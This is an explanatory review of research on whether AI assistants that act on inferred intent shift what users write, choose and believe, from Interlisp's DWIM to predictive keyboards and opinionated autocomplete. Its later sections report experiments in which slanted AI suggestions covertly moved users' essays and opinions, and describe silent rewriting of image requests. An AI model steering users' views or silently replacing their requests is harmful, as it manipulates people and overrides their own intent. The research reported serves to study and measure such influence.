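# Do assistants that act on inferred intent change what their users want?

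## What it means to infer, correct and change what a user wants

People ask AI assistants in ordinary language to draft letters, find products, produce pictures and write code. Few requests state everything the person wants, so the assistant works from inferred intent, its guess at what the user is trying to achieve, as opposed to what the user entered. Based on that guess, it may finish a sentence, fix a word or replace the request with its own fuller version. People are usually glad of this help, but it also affects what ends up on the page, and it may affect what they choose, believe or want.

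An assistant that misreads a user's goal delivers something other than what the user asked for, and the user still wants the original thing. An assistant can also change the goal, so that the user comes to want what it delivered. Better guessing reduces misreadings but does not prevent these changes. It may even conceal them, because users whose wishes have drifted towards the assistant's output and users whom the assistant understood would give the same answers in a satisfaction survey.

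### Why assistants guess

Google reports that one search query in ten contains a misspelling, and a search engine that took those misspellings literally would serve its users badly.

People also have to leave things out of their requests. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) cites a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which mapmakers seeking perfect accuracy produce a map the size of the empire. A request that specified every object, shadow and texture in a picture would similarly become as large as the picture. A sensible request omits most details and fails only when it omits details that matter. Someone who asks for a family at breakfast probably has no view on the wood of the table, unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Even people who have the full instruction tend not to pass all of it on. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn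 Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators hired to reproduce complete instructions through a chat interface did so only 34% of the time.

When a request leaves a gap, an assistant can ask or guess. Asking takes the user's time, though M R and colleagues trained an assistant to choose questions by how much the answers would improve the result, and it helped 76 participants match reference images more closely with fewer questions. Guessing is quicker and harder to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates ambiguous requests, which have two or more readings, from underspecified ones, which are clear but lack information that the answer depends on. Unlike competing readings, missing information isn't visible in the text, and a model can answer confidently by "silently assigning presumptive values" to whatever it never asked about.

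These presumptions are often good. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, listed 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, and left some out of the instructions. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format (70.7%) and worst on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather (22.9%). The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones very likely guess more. More importantly, the chance that OpenAI's GPT-4o would produce skimmable text without being asked fell by 48% between two versions, although the instructions had not changed. The presumptions therefore depend partly on the model version, and users who type the same words get different ones after an update.

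### From "Do What I Mean" to rewritten requests

The idea is older than language models. Warren Teitelman, a programmer at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, was working one night at a teletype whose keys stuck and doubled his letters, so his programs in the language Lisp kept failing. In *History of Interlisp* (2008), he writes that he realised any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood him, so he thought of having the computer "recognize my intent and correct my mistakes". He called it "Do What I Mean", or DWIM. He dates it to 1970, but Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968.

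When a program failed on an unrecognized name, DWIM compared what the user had typed with a list of likely names. If the closest match differed only slightly, such as by a doubled letter, DWIM substituted it, printed a message and let the program continue. If the match was looser, DWIM showed it to the user and waited for approval.

Despite its name, DWIM needed no idea of what the user was trying to achieve. According to the *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, its targets were errors that another Lisp programmer could fix without knowing the purpose of the program. The chapter also contains an argument for why a wrong correction did no harm: the program had already failed, the user would have had to step in anyway, and an UNDO command reversed the change. (Its writers allowed one exception, a mistaken correction that set off a destructive computation.)

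Today's assistants rewrite requests that had nothing wrong with them. OpenAI tells developers in its image tool documentation that the main model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance" before it makes the picture. Microsoft tells customers who use the older image model DALL-E 3 through its cloud service that they cannot turn this step off. DWIM's no-harm argument does not apply here, because an unrevised request for a dog in a park would still have produced a dog in a park. No failure alerts the user to the change, and "improved performance" is a different goal from matching what the user meant. In *The Intercepted Self*, a philosophical paper without measurements, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) expect assistants to go further and anticipate what a person would have set out to do, which they call intercepting the person's initiative.

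### Suggestions and corrections

A suggestion is text or an option that the system offers and the user may accept, edit or ignore. A correction is a change that the system makes to the user's own input, either to match what it infers the user meant or to replace that with something it rates more highly. Turning "teh" into "the" is an example of the first kind of correction, and turning a curt sentence into a polite one is an example of the second.

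DWIM could either suggest a correction or make it. In CAUTIOUS mode, it printed the intended fix and waited for the user to answer yes or no. In TRUSTING mode, it made most corrections at once and reported them. For most fixes, DWIM treated silence as a yes after a set interval, which blurred the line between suggesting and correcting. Teitelman recalls users who started a computation, went for coffee and came back to find it finished, with several corrections made. They nominally had a choice, but DWIM had applied the default while they were away.

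Corrections also differ in whether the user can see them. A visible correction shows the user what changed, as DWIM's messages did. DWIM also made a few silent corrections. When it met a name with an apostrophe in front, it expanded the apostrophe into the command it abbreviates, without showing a message or asking for approval. This mattered little because the apostrophe had one accepted meaning. Rewriting an image request can matter much more. OpenAI and Microsoft both return the revised text in a separate field of the response, where a developer can read it, but the person who typed the request sees it only if the developer's application displays it. In studies of how assistants affect users, a user's failure to object to a silent correction is therefore no evidence that the user agreed with it.

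### Four levels of effect

Suppose a tenant's heating has been off for three weeks. She asks an assistant for a blunt complaint to her landlord, and it writes a conciliatory letter that sympathises with the landlord's difficulties and proposes a meeting. The assistant has misread what she wants, or has decided that a softer letter would serve her better. Whether it has changed anything about her is a separate question, and a change could occur at any of four levels.

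If she sends the letter, there is an output shift, which means that what a person produces with the assistant differs from what they would have produced without it. She would have written something harsher on her own. A choice shift occurs when the assistant leads a person to pick a different option. She had meant to report the landlord to the council, but with the soft letter in front of her she opts for the meeting. An attitude shift is a difference in the opinion a person reports afterwards, when the assistant is no longer helping. Asked about her landlord the next day, she calls him a reasonable man with a difficult building, where otherwise she would have called him negligent. The deepest level is a lasting preference change, a change in what a person wants that persists over time and in situations without the assistant. When the boiler fails in another flat a year later, she has no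 assistant at hand and wants to settle things gently, though she used to want to insist on her rights.

Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the next. She may send the soft letter because it is late and the letter is ready, and still go to the council in the morning. She may take the meeting as a tactic while thinking the landlord is a crook. She may speak kindly of him the next day because she has just signed a kind letter, but be furious again by the weekend. A deeper effect can also occur without a shallower one. She could read the soft draft, throw it away and send her own blunt version, yet come away half persuaded that the landlord had a point, which would be an attitude shift without an output shift.

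Her endorsement of the letter, meaning her approval of it as expressing what she thinks or wants, doesn't show which of these possibilities is true. She might approve because the assistant had seen that she was less angry than she sounded, or because reading the draft made her less angry.

### The baseline

Each of these comparisons needs a baseline of what the person would have written, chosen or wanted without the assistant. What the person wanted beforehand is a poor substitute, because people change their minds anyway.

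The induced preference shift is the part of a change in preferences that the system caused. Suppose 60% of a group of tenants prefer a conciliatory approach to disputes, and after six months with the assistant 80% do. If the figure would have risen to 70% without the assistant, perhaps because landlords made repairs, then the induced preference shift is 80 − 70 = 10 points, not 20. A before-and-after comparison can also miss an effect entirely. If the figure had stayed at 60% with the assistant, the comparison would show no change, even though the assistant had prevented a 10-point rise.

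Nobody can observe the same tenant over the same months both with and without the assistant. Researchers therefore estimate the baseline, most reliably from a second group randomly assigned to go without the assistant. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) instead simulates how users' preferences would have evolved if the system had picked its recommendations at random, and uses that baseline to build formal measures of the shift. Researchers also need to specify what "without the assistant" means in every study. A tenant with a blank page, one with a template from a tenants' union and one with a spelling checker may write three different letters, and the size of the shift depends on which of them is the comparison.

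### If there was no preference to begin with

The 60% in this example presupposes that tenants have a preference that a survey can find. Psychologists have given good reasons to doubt that. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (2006), a collection of research that they edited, ask whether we know what we want or construct our preferences on the spot. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the two ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, which Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), an earlier article of the same name, describes. Players considered two bets:

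- an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, against a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, against a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. Players also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second. Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, while people who choose look mainly at the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a series of experiments to eliminate the effect, but it persisted. Other researchers later eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few people face those conditions when they ask for help with a letter.

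Which bet these players preferred seems to depend on how they were asked. Slovic concludes that in complex or unfamiliar decisions people build their preferences as they go rather than reading them off a "master list". This is a serious objection to the claim that assistants change what users want. If the tenant had never thought about tone before she typed "blunt", perhaps she had no settled wish that the assistant could alter, and the soft letter only helped form one.

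In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they imagined buying. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before stating a preference. They could state one in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. An assistant that refused to influence these shoppers would have left each of them without a preference on at least one feature. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude more generally that AI systems cannot avoid shaping preferences, and that the useful question is which kinds of influence are acceptable.

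The objection rules out describing the problem as an assistant changing a preference the user already had, but we can still compare what users want with and without the assistant. Suppose none of the tenants had a view on tone beforehand. If 80% of them settle on a conciliatory tone with the assistant and 70% do without it, the assistant accounts for a 10-point shift towards a conciliatory tone. The casino experiment also relies on a comparison. Lichtenstein and Slovic could show that pricing bets favours the one with the big win only because they also had the same players' choices between bets. Preferences that people form on the spot still lean in predictable ways, depending on what is in front of them. The comparison can't show whether that lean is bad, because a shopper who wants a fabric after learning what it is like has also undergone an induced shift.

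Even constructed preferences can return to an earlier level after they shift. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had 28 students rate features of a job, such as the salary and the commute, before they saw two job offers, when they chose between the offers, and a week later. When the students chose, their ratings had shifted in favour of the job they were taking, and a combined score had risen from 0.41 to 0.95. A week later the score was 0.10, which was not statistically different from the starting score. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of offers, the ratings of three of the four groups had returned to their starting level within 10 to 15 minutes.

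A shift at the point of decision can therefore be real and measurable but disappear within minutes, and researchers who stop measuring at the decision can't distinguish it from a lasting change. However, the experiments were small, the jobs were imaginary, and no assistant was steering anyone. Simon and colleagues also expect some shifts to last, especially when people face a kind of decision for the first time and learn from it, such as a new parent choosing a pushchair. A tenant writing her first complaint to a landlord is in a similar position.

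## Predictive keyboards and suggested replies

Word prediction began as an aid for people with motor impairments and later became standard on phones. For a long time researchers judged it by speed and accuracy alone. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) point out in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* that nearly all of these researchers gave participants a sentence to copy, so the content stayed the same whatever the keyboard suggested. Researchers could detect a shift in what people wrote only once they let them write their own text.

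### How a keyboard ranks words

A predictive keyboard relies on a language model, a program that uses a large body of text to estimate how likely each word is to follow the words already typed. The keyboard usually shows the three most likely words. When the user types a letter, it limits the suggestions to words that start with that letter.

Suppose that after "a baseball" the model gives "player" a probability of 50%, "game" 20%, "bat" 10% and "hitter" 1%. The first three will include the word the writer wants in 50 + 20 + 10 = 80% of cases. Replacing "bat" with "hitter" would lower that to 71%, so a keyboard designed to save typing leaves "hitter" out, even for the writer who wants it. Ranking also exaggerates differences in frequency, because all writers see "player" when only half want it, and none see "hitter" before typing an "h", even though 1% want it.

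The model also has no information about the subject except what the writer has typed so far. A keyboard may well offer "shirt" after "a man in a", but nothing in those words indicates that the shirt is red. The words that make a description specific are often the hardest for a model to predict.

The training text adds its own slant. If it contains more praise than complaint, a positive phrase will outrank an equally apt negative one. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, tried to remove this slant by training a model on Yelp restaurant reviews, with equal numbers for each rating from one to five stars. They then compared the phrases it suggested with what reviewers had written at the same point. At the start of a sentence, raters still judged the suggested phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. This may be because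 even one-star reviews contain pleasant phrases, such as those about the friend who recommended the restaurant. Single-word suggestions had no clear slant.

### Restaurant reviews and image captions

Arnold and colleagues tested whether a slant in the suggestions carries over into people's writing. They asked 38 people to review four places they had visited, two better than average and two worse. Participants first gave each place a star rating, then wrote the reviews on their own phones. For each new set of suggestions, the keyboard generated 400 candidate phrases. Throughout each review, it favoured phrases typical of either five-star or one-star reviews, as long as they were still reasonably probable. The experimenters called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would not take them as hints about what to write.

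Raters scored every sentence in the 152 reviews from 0 to 2 for positive content. The average was 1.22 with positively slanted suggestions and 0.98 with negatively slanted ones. That difference is about three-quarters of the difference associated with one extra star. The amount of negative content did not change significantly, but this was a weak test, because even the negatively slanted suggestions were slightly positive on average. Everyone in the experiment had suggestions, so it didn't measure how far either keyboard moved people from what they would have written without them.

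The caption experiment had that baseline. Arnold and colleagues asked 109 people to describe 12 pictures each, which produced 1,308 captions. Each participant used three keyboards: one with no suggestions, one that always showed three, and one that showed them only when the model was fairly confident. The researchers counted a word as predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They also applied this test to captions written without suggestions, so they could compare the content of captions from all three keyboards.

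Captions averaged 14.6 words without suggestions and 13.9 when suggestions were always visible. Unpredictable words fell from 6.7 to 5.6 per caption. Predictable words rose from 7.9 to 8.3, which could be chance. Captions were shortest, at 13.4 words, when suggestions appeared only if the model was confident, so this restriction did not restore the lost detail.

Arnold and colleagues propose two mechanisms. A writer may use a suggested word in place of a less common one, such as "man" instead of "hitter". A writer may also skip a word, as when someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" among the suggestions, taps it and leaves out "green". Of the captions written without suggestions, 69% had at least one point where a suggestion could have led the writer to skip a word in this way. Writers with constant suggestions also used about 0.3 fewer adjectives per caption, and the missing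 ones included colours. The researchers thought of these checks after seeing the results, so the checks support the explanation but don't confirm it.

The participants liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they gave only 20 of 327 votes to the one without suggestions. Their preference was partly justified, since suggestions made most of them faster and 73 of the 124 captions with typing errors were written on the keyboard without suggestions. But the participants left out detail even though the researchers had asked for specific captions and offered a bonus for the best. One of the restaurant reviewers noticed a similar effect and accepted it, saying of the suggestions, "They definitely make my writing more generic, but I don't mind that."

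### Suggested replies

Suggested replies let people send a whole message with one tap. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2017 figure that such replies made up 12% of all messages sent through Gmail. The paper reports two experiments on how these replies affect the tone of a conversation.

In the first experiment, 219 pairs of workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk discussed how the site should deal with unfairly rejected work. The researchers decided at random, separately for each person, who would see replies suggested by Google's software. People with suggestions sent 10.2% more messages per minute, and their messages were slightly more positive, by 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers scored only what people had typed, the difference was no longer statistically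 significant. They conclude that seeing suggestions did not affect the tone of people's own words. That conclusion is too strong for this experiment, because the estimate only fell from 0.026 to 0.019, so people's typing may have changed a little too.

The second experiment gives better evidence. Another 291 pairs of people saw Google's suggested replies, only positive suggestions (such as "I like it"), only negative ones (such as "I don't get it") or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than those with positive suggestions or Google's. The groups hardly differed when messages sent by tapping a suggestion were excluded, so most of the shift came from text that people had sent but not written. Conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with none.

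Suggestions did affect typed messages indirectly. In the first experiment, people whose partners used more suggested replies wrote more positively, even in the messages they typed. They did not know which of their partner's messages were suggestions, so they were probably just answering friendly messages with friendly messages. Suggestions can therefore change how someone writes even if that person has never seen one, so people without suggestions are not a baseline for unassisted conversation if their partners have them.

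### Gender stereotypes that writers kept

Writers do not always follow suggestions. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, a study first posted in 2024, Baumler and Daumé (2026) asked 414 people to continue seven short stories on a simulated phone keyboard. Of these, 340 saw three suggested words at a time and 74 saw none. The researchers prompted Meta's language model Llama 2 to suggest words that either matched a stereotype or went against it. For a story about a visit to the doctor, for example, it might favour "he" or "she". They collected 2,865 stories. Another model identified the characters' gender from names, pronouns and similar cues, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

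The table gives the number of stories that followed the gender stereotype for every one that went against it.

| Story | No suggestions | Suggestions matching the stereotype | Suggestions against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Joe's wedding | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's wedding | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

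Suggestions that matched the stereotype had no significant effect on any of these stories; the jump from 14.7 to 34.3 for presidents is based on only a few stories about women. Most people already made the president a man, so the keyboard only suggested what they would have written anyway. A heavily biased system can therefore leave what people write measurably unchanged if they already share its bias.

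Suggestions against the stereotype led writers to include more women as presidents and detectives, but still fewer women than men. In the United States, 26.3% of detectives are women. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested women at that rate, 17.7% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. To reach 26.3% in the stories, it would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time.

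Some suggestions had little or no effect. In stories about Joe getting married, suggesting a male partner made no significant difference, although suggesting a female partner for Sherry did. Only 8 of the 162 stories written with suggestions of a threatening president contained one. When the keyboard suggested a threatening woman, participants wrote about more women presidents than they did without suggestions, but made them benevolent. They apparently accepted the suggested gender and rejected the threatening character.

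Participants who rated women as more competent than men were more likely to go along with suggestions of a female detective. (The survey asked how their close friends saw the two groups, to make honest answers easier.) Suggestions may therefore have the most influence when the writer has no strong objection to them.

### Indian and American writers

Newer assistants complete whole phrases mid-sentence. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested completions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They were randomly assigned to write with or without suggestions. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food, and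 always Christmas for festivals.

Suggestions cut the time per task by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. They supplied 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. To measure how similar the two groups' essays were, the researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of this change came from the Indian essays. Assisted Indian essays moved closer to unassisted American ones than assisted American essays did to unassisted Indian ones.

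A classifier trained to tell which country a writer came from was right 90.6% of the time on essays written without suggestions and 83.5% on essays written with them. For the leave request, which had no mentions of food or festivals to reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. A classifier that always answered "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 writers with suggestions were Indian. Grammar correction does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy, because suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian essays.

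The direction of these results is plausible, but their precision is overstated. The similarity comparison for essays written without suggestions uses 2,784 pairs from only 53 people, and the significance test treats those pairs as independent. Agarwal and colleagues also compared whole essays, including the accepted suggestions. If the same model writes about half the text in both groups, the essays will become more alike even if nobody types anything differently. Hohenstein and colleagues could rule this out for chat messages by removing the tapped replies.

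Two essays about Diwali, the Indian festival both writers had chosen as their favourite, show the drift. One participant, writing without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. The other, writing with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks, but also "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would fit almost any festival.

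Agarwal and colleagues see a possible sign of changing preferences in what people chose to write about. Three Indian participants chose sushi with suggestions, and none did without them. This is weak evidence, because if three of the 60 Indian participants had already loved sushi, all three would have landed in the larger group, the one with suggestions, about 21% of the time by chance. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians without suggestions and 5 of the 36 with them, which is nearly the same share. Indian public figures made up 54% of choices without suggestions and 44% with them, but a difference of that size could also easily occur by chance in groups this small. The researchers say that their sample is too small for strong conclusions, and that participants often ignored the first suggestion in favour of what they actually liked.

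### Can saved effort explain the shifts?

The caption study draws on a theory of communication in which people choose words by weighing their effect on the reader against the effort of producing them. A suggestion can change the effort without changing anything else. Suppose a writer values "hitter" at 14 points and "man" at 10, and each keypress subtracts one point. Without suggestions, "hitter" is worth 14 − 6 = 8 and "man" is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so she types "hitter". If the keyboard suggests "man", entering it takes one tap, so it is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and she chooses it. She still thinks "hitter" is the better word and will go back to it when the suggestion is gone.

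This explanation fits the chat experiments, where most of the shift was in the tapped replies, and the gender experiment, where writers took suggestions they didn't mind and typed their own words when a suggestion spoiled the story. If it is right, longer suggestions, which save more work, should have larger effects. In his dissertation, Arnold (2020) found that phrase suggestions made writing more predictable than single-word suggestions did. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of answering email on a phone in a study of 126 people. Replies that participants built up sentence by sentence, with optional help from a language model, were more varied than replies that started from a complete AI draft.

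A wish to save keypresses cannot by itself explain the shorter captions, as Arnold and colleagues recognise. If "green" was worth typing on a keyboard without suggestions, it was still worth typing on one with them, because it took no more keypresses. People who only wanted to save keypresses would have written their shortest captions when they had to type every letter, but they wrote their longest captions then.

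Mental effort is a better candidate. Participants in the caption study rated the work about one point more mentally demanding on a seven-point scale when they had no suggestions. According to *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (2026), people often find suggestions less effortful despite the drawbacks of using them. When people write with inline completions, reading a suggestion can also replace thinking of something to say, as Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reactive Writers*. A writer who skips "green" may never have weighed it against anything, because "tennis" appeared first. This is less benign than deliberately trading precision for speed, since she may lose a word she would have preferred to keep. But it does not mean she has come to prefer captions without colours.

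A follow-up to the study of Indian and American writers also suggests that people accept an AI's wording to save effort. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave 149 people from the two countries similar tasks. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values on topics such as religion and trust, and they relied on the AI for 20% less of their text on average. The researchers attribute heavy reliance to satisficing, or taking the first acceptable option to save time and thought. If participants had wanted the suggested wording, a bar chart would probably not have put them off, especially as most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values it showed. However, participants may have guessed from the chart what the researchers hoped to see.

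To distinguish saved effort from a changed preference, researchers need to look at what people write or think once the suggestions are gone. The caption study provides limited evidence on this. Its participants used the three keyboards in varying orders, so many had already written with suggestions when they reached the keyboard without them. Captions written on that keyboard were still longer and less predictable on average, so the suggestions' effect on wording did not fully carry over to the next few pictures.

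The restaurant study came closer to measuring an attitude shift, because its participants rated each restaurant again after reviewing it. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars after participants wrote with positive suggestions and by 0.10 after they wrote with negative ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 38 participants the experiment could easily have missed a real change of opinion.

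## Autocomplete that argues one side of a question

The restaurant experiment left open whether slanted suggestions change opinions, because 38 participants were too few to distinguish a small change from chance. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied a similar question with 1,506 people and a language model that could write whole sentences. Two later studies by overlapping teams tested the same kind of assistant on other political topics and examined how it influences writers.

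### A writing assistant with a view on social media

Participants saw a copy of a Reddit discussion page that asked whether social media is good for society, and had to reply in at least five sentences. The researchers chose this question because people had mixed views on it and were willing to think it over. The researchers randomly assigned 507 people to write without help, 508 to write with an assistant that praised social media, and 491 with one that criticised it.

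The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. About a second and a half after a writer stopped typing, the assistant began to suggest a continuation in grey text, which appeared letter by letter. The suggestion was usually at least two sentences long. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, request another or carry on typing.

To give the model an opinion, the researchers placed a hidden instruction before the writer's text, telling it to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. But when a writer argued firmly for the other side, the model continued the writer's argument, as autocomplete normally does. The researchers therefore added another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, which made the model favor its assigned side again. It then supported that side in 86% of the full sentences it suggested and 62% of its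 completions of sentences the writer had begun. In effect, the researchers had to stop the assistant from acting on inferred intent, so their experiment tests what suggestions can do when, unlike ordinary autocomplete, they disregard the writer's opinion.

A separate group of 500 people judged whether each sentence in the finished posts argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Without help, 28% of sentences argued that it is good and 38% that it is bad. Writers with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably ratios of odds rather than of probabilities. In that case, the favourable assistant raised the share of approving sentences from 28% to about 44%, not to 57%. On a scale from −1 (bad)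 to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 points, or half a standard deviation.

Paid participants may accept suggestions just to finish sooner. The shift was larger among people who wrote for less than 160 seconds, at 0.38 points, but it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Convenience probably explains part of the effect, but the comparison can't show how much, because people chose how long to spend and those with firmer views may have taken longer. Few participants let the assistant write most of their text. Overall, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted 11.5% whole, and about one in four accepted no suggestions.

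### Opinions after the assistant was gone

The researchers then asked participants whether, overall, social media is good for society. They did not ask straight after the writing task, so that participants would be less likely to guess the study's purpose. Of those who had written without help, 35% said yes and 33% said no. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said yes. Compared with the group that had no help, average opinion was 0.22 standard deviations more positive among users of the favourable assistant and 0.19 more negative among users of the critical one. The two assistants differed only in slant, so the gap of about 0.4 between their users must come from the slant rather than from having help.

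This is an attitude shift, since nobody was suggesting answers to the survey. Saved effort could explain much of what happened with predictive keyboards, but it cannot directly explain this shift, because one survey answer took no more effort than another. The attitude shift was about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 for the output shift. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because one survey question measures opinion less precisely than several judged sentences do. Even so, many people apparently wrote posts that were more one-sided than their opinions.

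The researchers had not asked for opinions beforehand, because people who have stated an opinion may feel bound to it. They asked participants at the end what they had thought before the discussion. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions almost equal, but their recollections differed by 14% of a standard deviation. The researchers treat this difference as an effect of the assistant. Participants had apparently adjusted their memory of what they used to think. A user who is asked whether an assistant changed her mind may therefore underestimate the change, because she may be comparing her new opinion with a memory that has also shifted.

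Most participants did not notice the slant. Among those whose own view matched the assistant's, 10% considered its suggestions unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% did, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about 20% of the people who disagreed with it thought it had inspired or changed their argument. (The researchers sorted people into these groups by their recollected opinions, so the percentages are approximate.)

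### Standardised tests, the death penalty and fracking

The earlier experiment covered only one topic, and its survey had no reliable baseline, so it could not settle the matter. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both, meaning they set down their plans before collecting the data.

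In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) interviews Williams-Ceci and describes the experiments. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests in education. Some had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones. Participants who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who had written alone.

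On this scale, 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The average would shift by half a point if half of the writers moved from "not sure" to a mild yes and the rest didn't move. It would shift by the same amount if one writer in eight went from a firm no to a firm yes and the rest didn't move. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, though the first is easier to believe after one short essay.

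In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some of these topics and conservative on others. When one participant began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

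The researchers had measured everyone's opinion weeks before the writing task, so they could track each person's change without relying on memory and subtract any change that would have happened anyway. The people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, and those who wrote alone did not shift. This is stronger evidence than the social media experiment provides, because it covers topics on which many people have taken sides for years and because differences in starting opinions are unlikely to explain the result.

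As before, the writers were generally unaware of the assistant's influence. Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who had help said the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", and that most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

### The same arguments as static text

To check whether the assistant's arguments alone had persuaded the writers, as an article might, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave a third group in the testing experiment a list of those arguments to read before writing, with no autocomplete. The list had a weaker effect than the interactive suggestions. The researchers conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the biased views into their own writing.

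The result shows that the content of the arguments doesn't explain the whole effect. It is less clear that the act of writing makes the difference, because the two groups differed in other ways. People who read the list saw the arguments once, before they started, while people with autocomplete saw them repeatedly, when they were looking for something to say and closer in time to the survey. A fairer comparison would show the same arguments at the same moments, in a form that people could read but not insert.

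Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so comparing those who accepted none with the whole group that wrote alone is not a randomised test. The comparison probably understates the shift, though. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none had started out further from its position than the average participant.

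This group's opinions changed even though its members didn't use the tab key to accept the assistant's suggestions. Either reading the suggestions was enough to change their opinions, or the suggestions got into their essays some other way.

### Writing by reacting

Bhat and colleagues looked for such routes. They had 19 people from the United States and Britain write about social media with an assistant that either favoured or criticised it, and interviewed them immediately afterwards. They replayed each writing session, stopped it at moments such as the arrival of a suggestion, and asked what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 social media experiment, so this part of the study helps explain the earlier result but does not replicate it.

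Psychologists usually describe writing as a process in which the writer searches memory for something to say, puts it into words and then judges the result. Bhat and colleagues found that when writers were shown suggestions, they often began by judging the suggested text instead. The researchers call this pattern reactive writing and divide it into three steps.

**Suggestions capture the writer's attention.** Writers pause to think, and the pause triggers a suggestion. One participant, a trained writer, said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This participant started typing faster to keep the suggestions from appearing.

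In the logs, people with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. They would have paused for some of that time anyway, so the researchers calculated how long suggestions would have appeared to the people who wrote alone, which was 72 seconds. People with an assistant probably spent the remaining time, almost 40 seconds, reading and evaluating suggestions. The assistant saved little time, but it seems to have shifted some of it from composing to evaluating. Interviewees said that judging a finished sentence took less effort than composing one, which may be why they accepted the shift.

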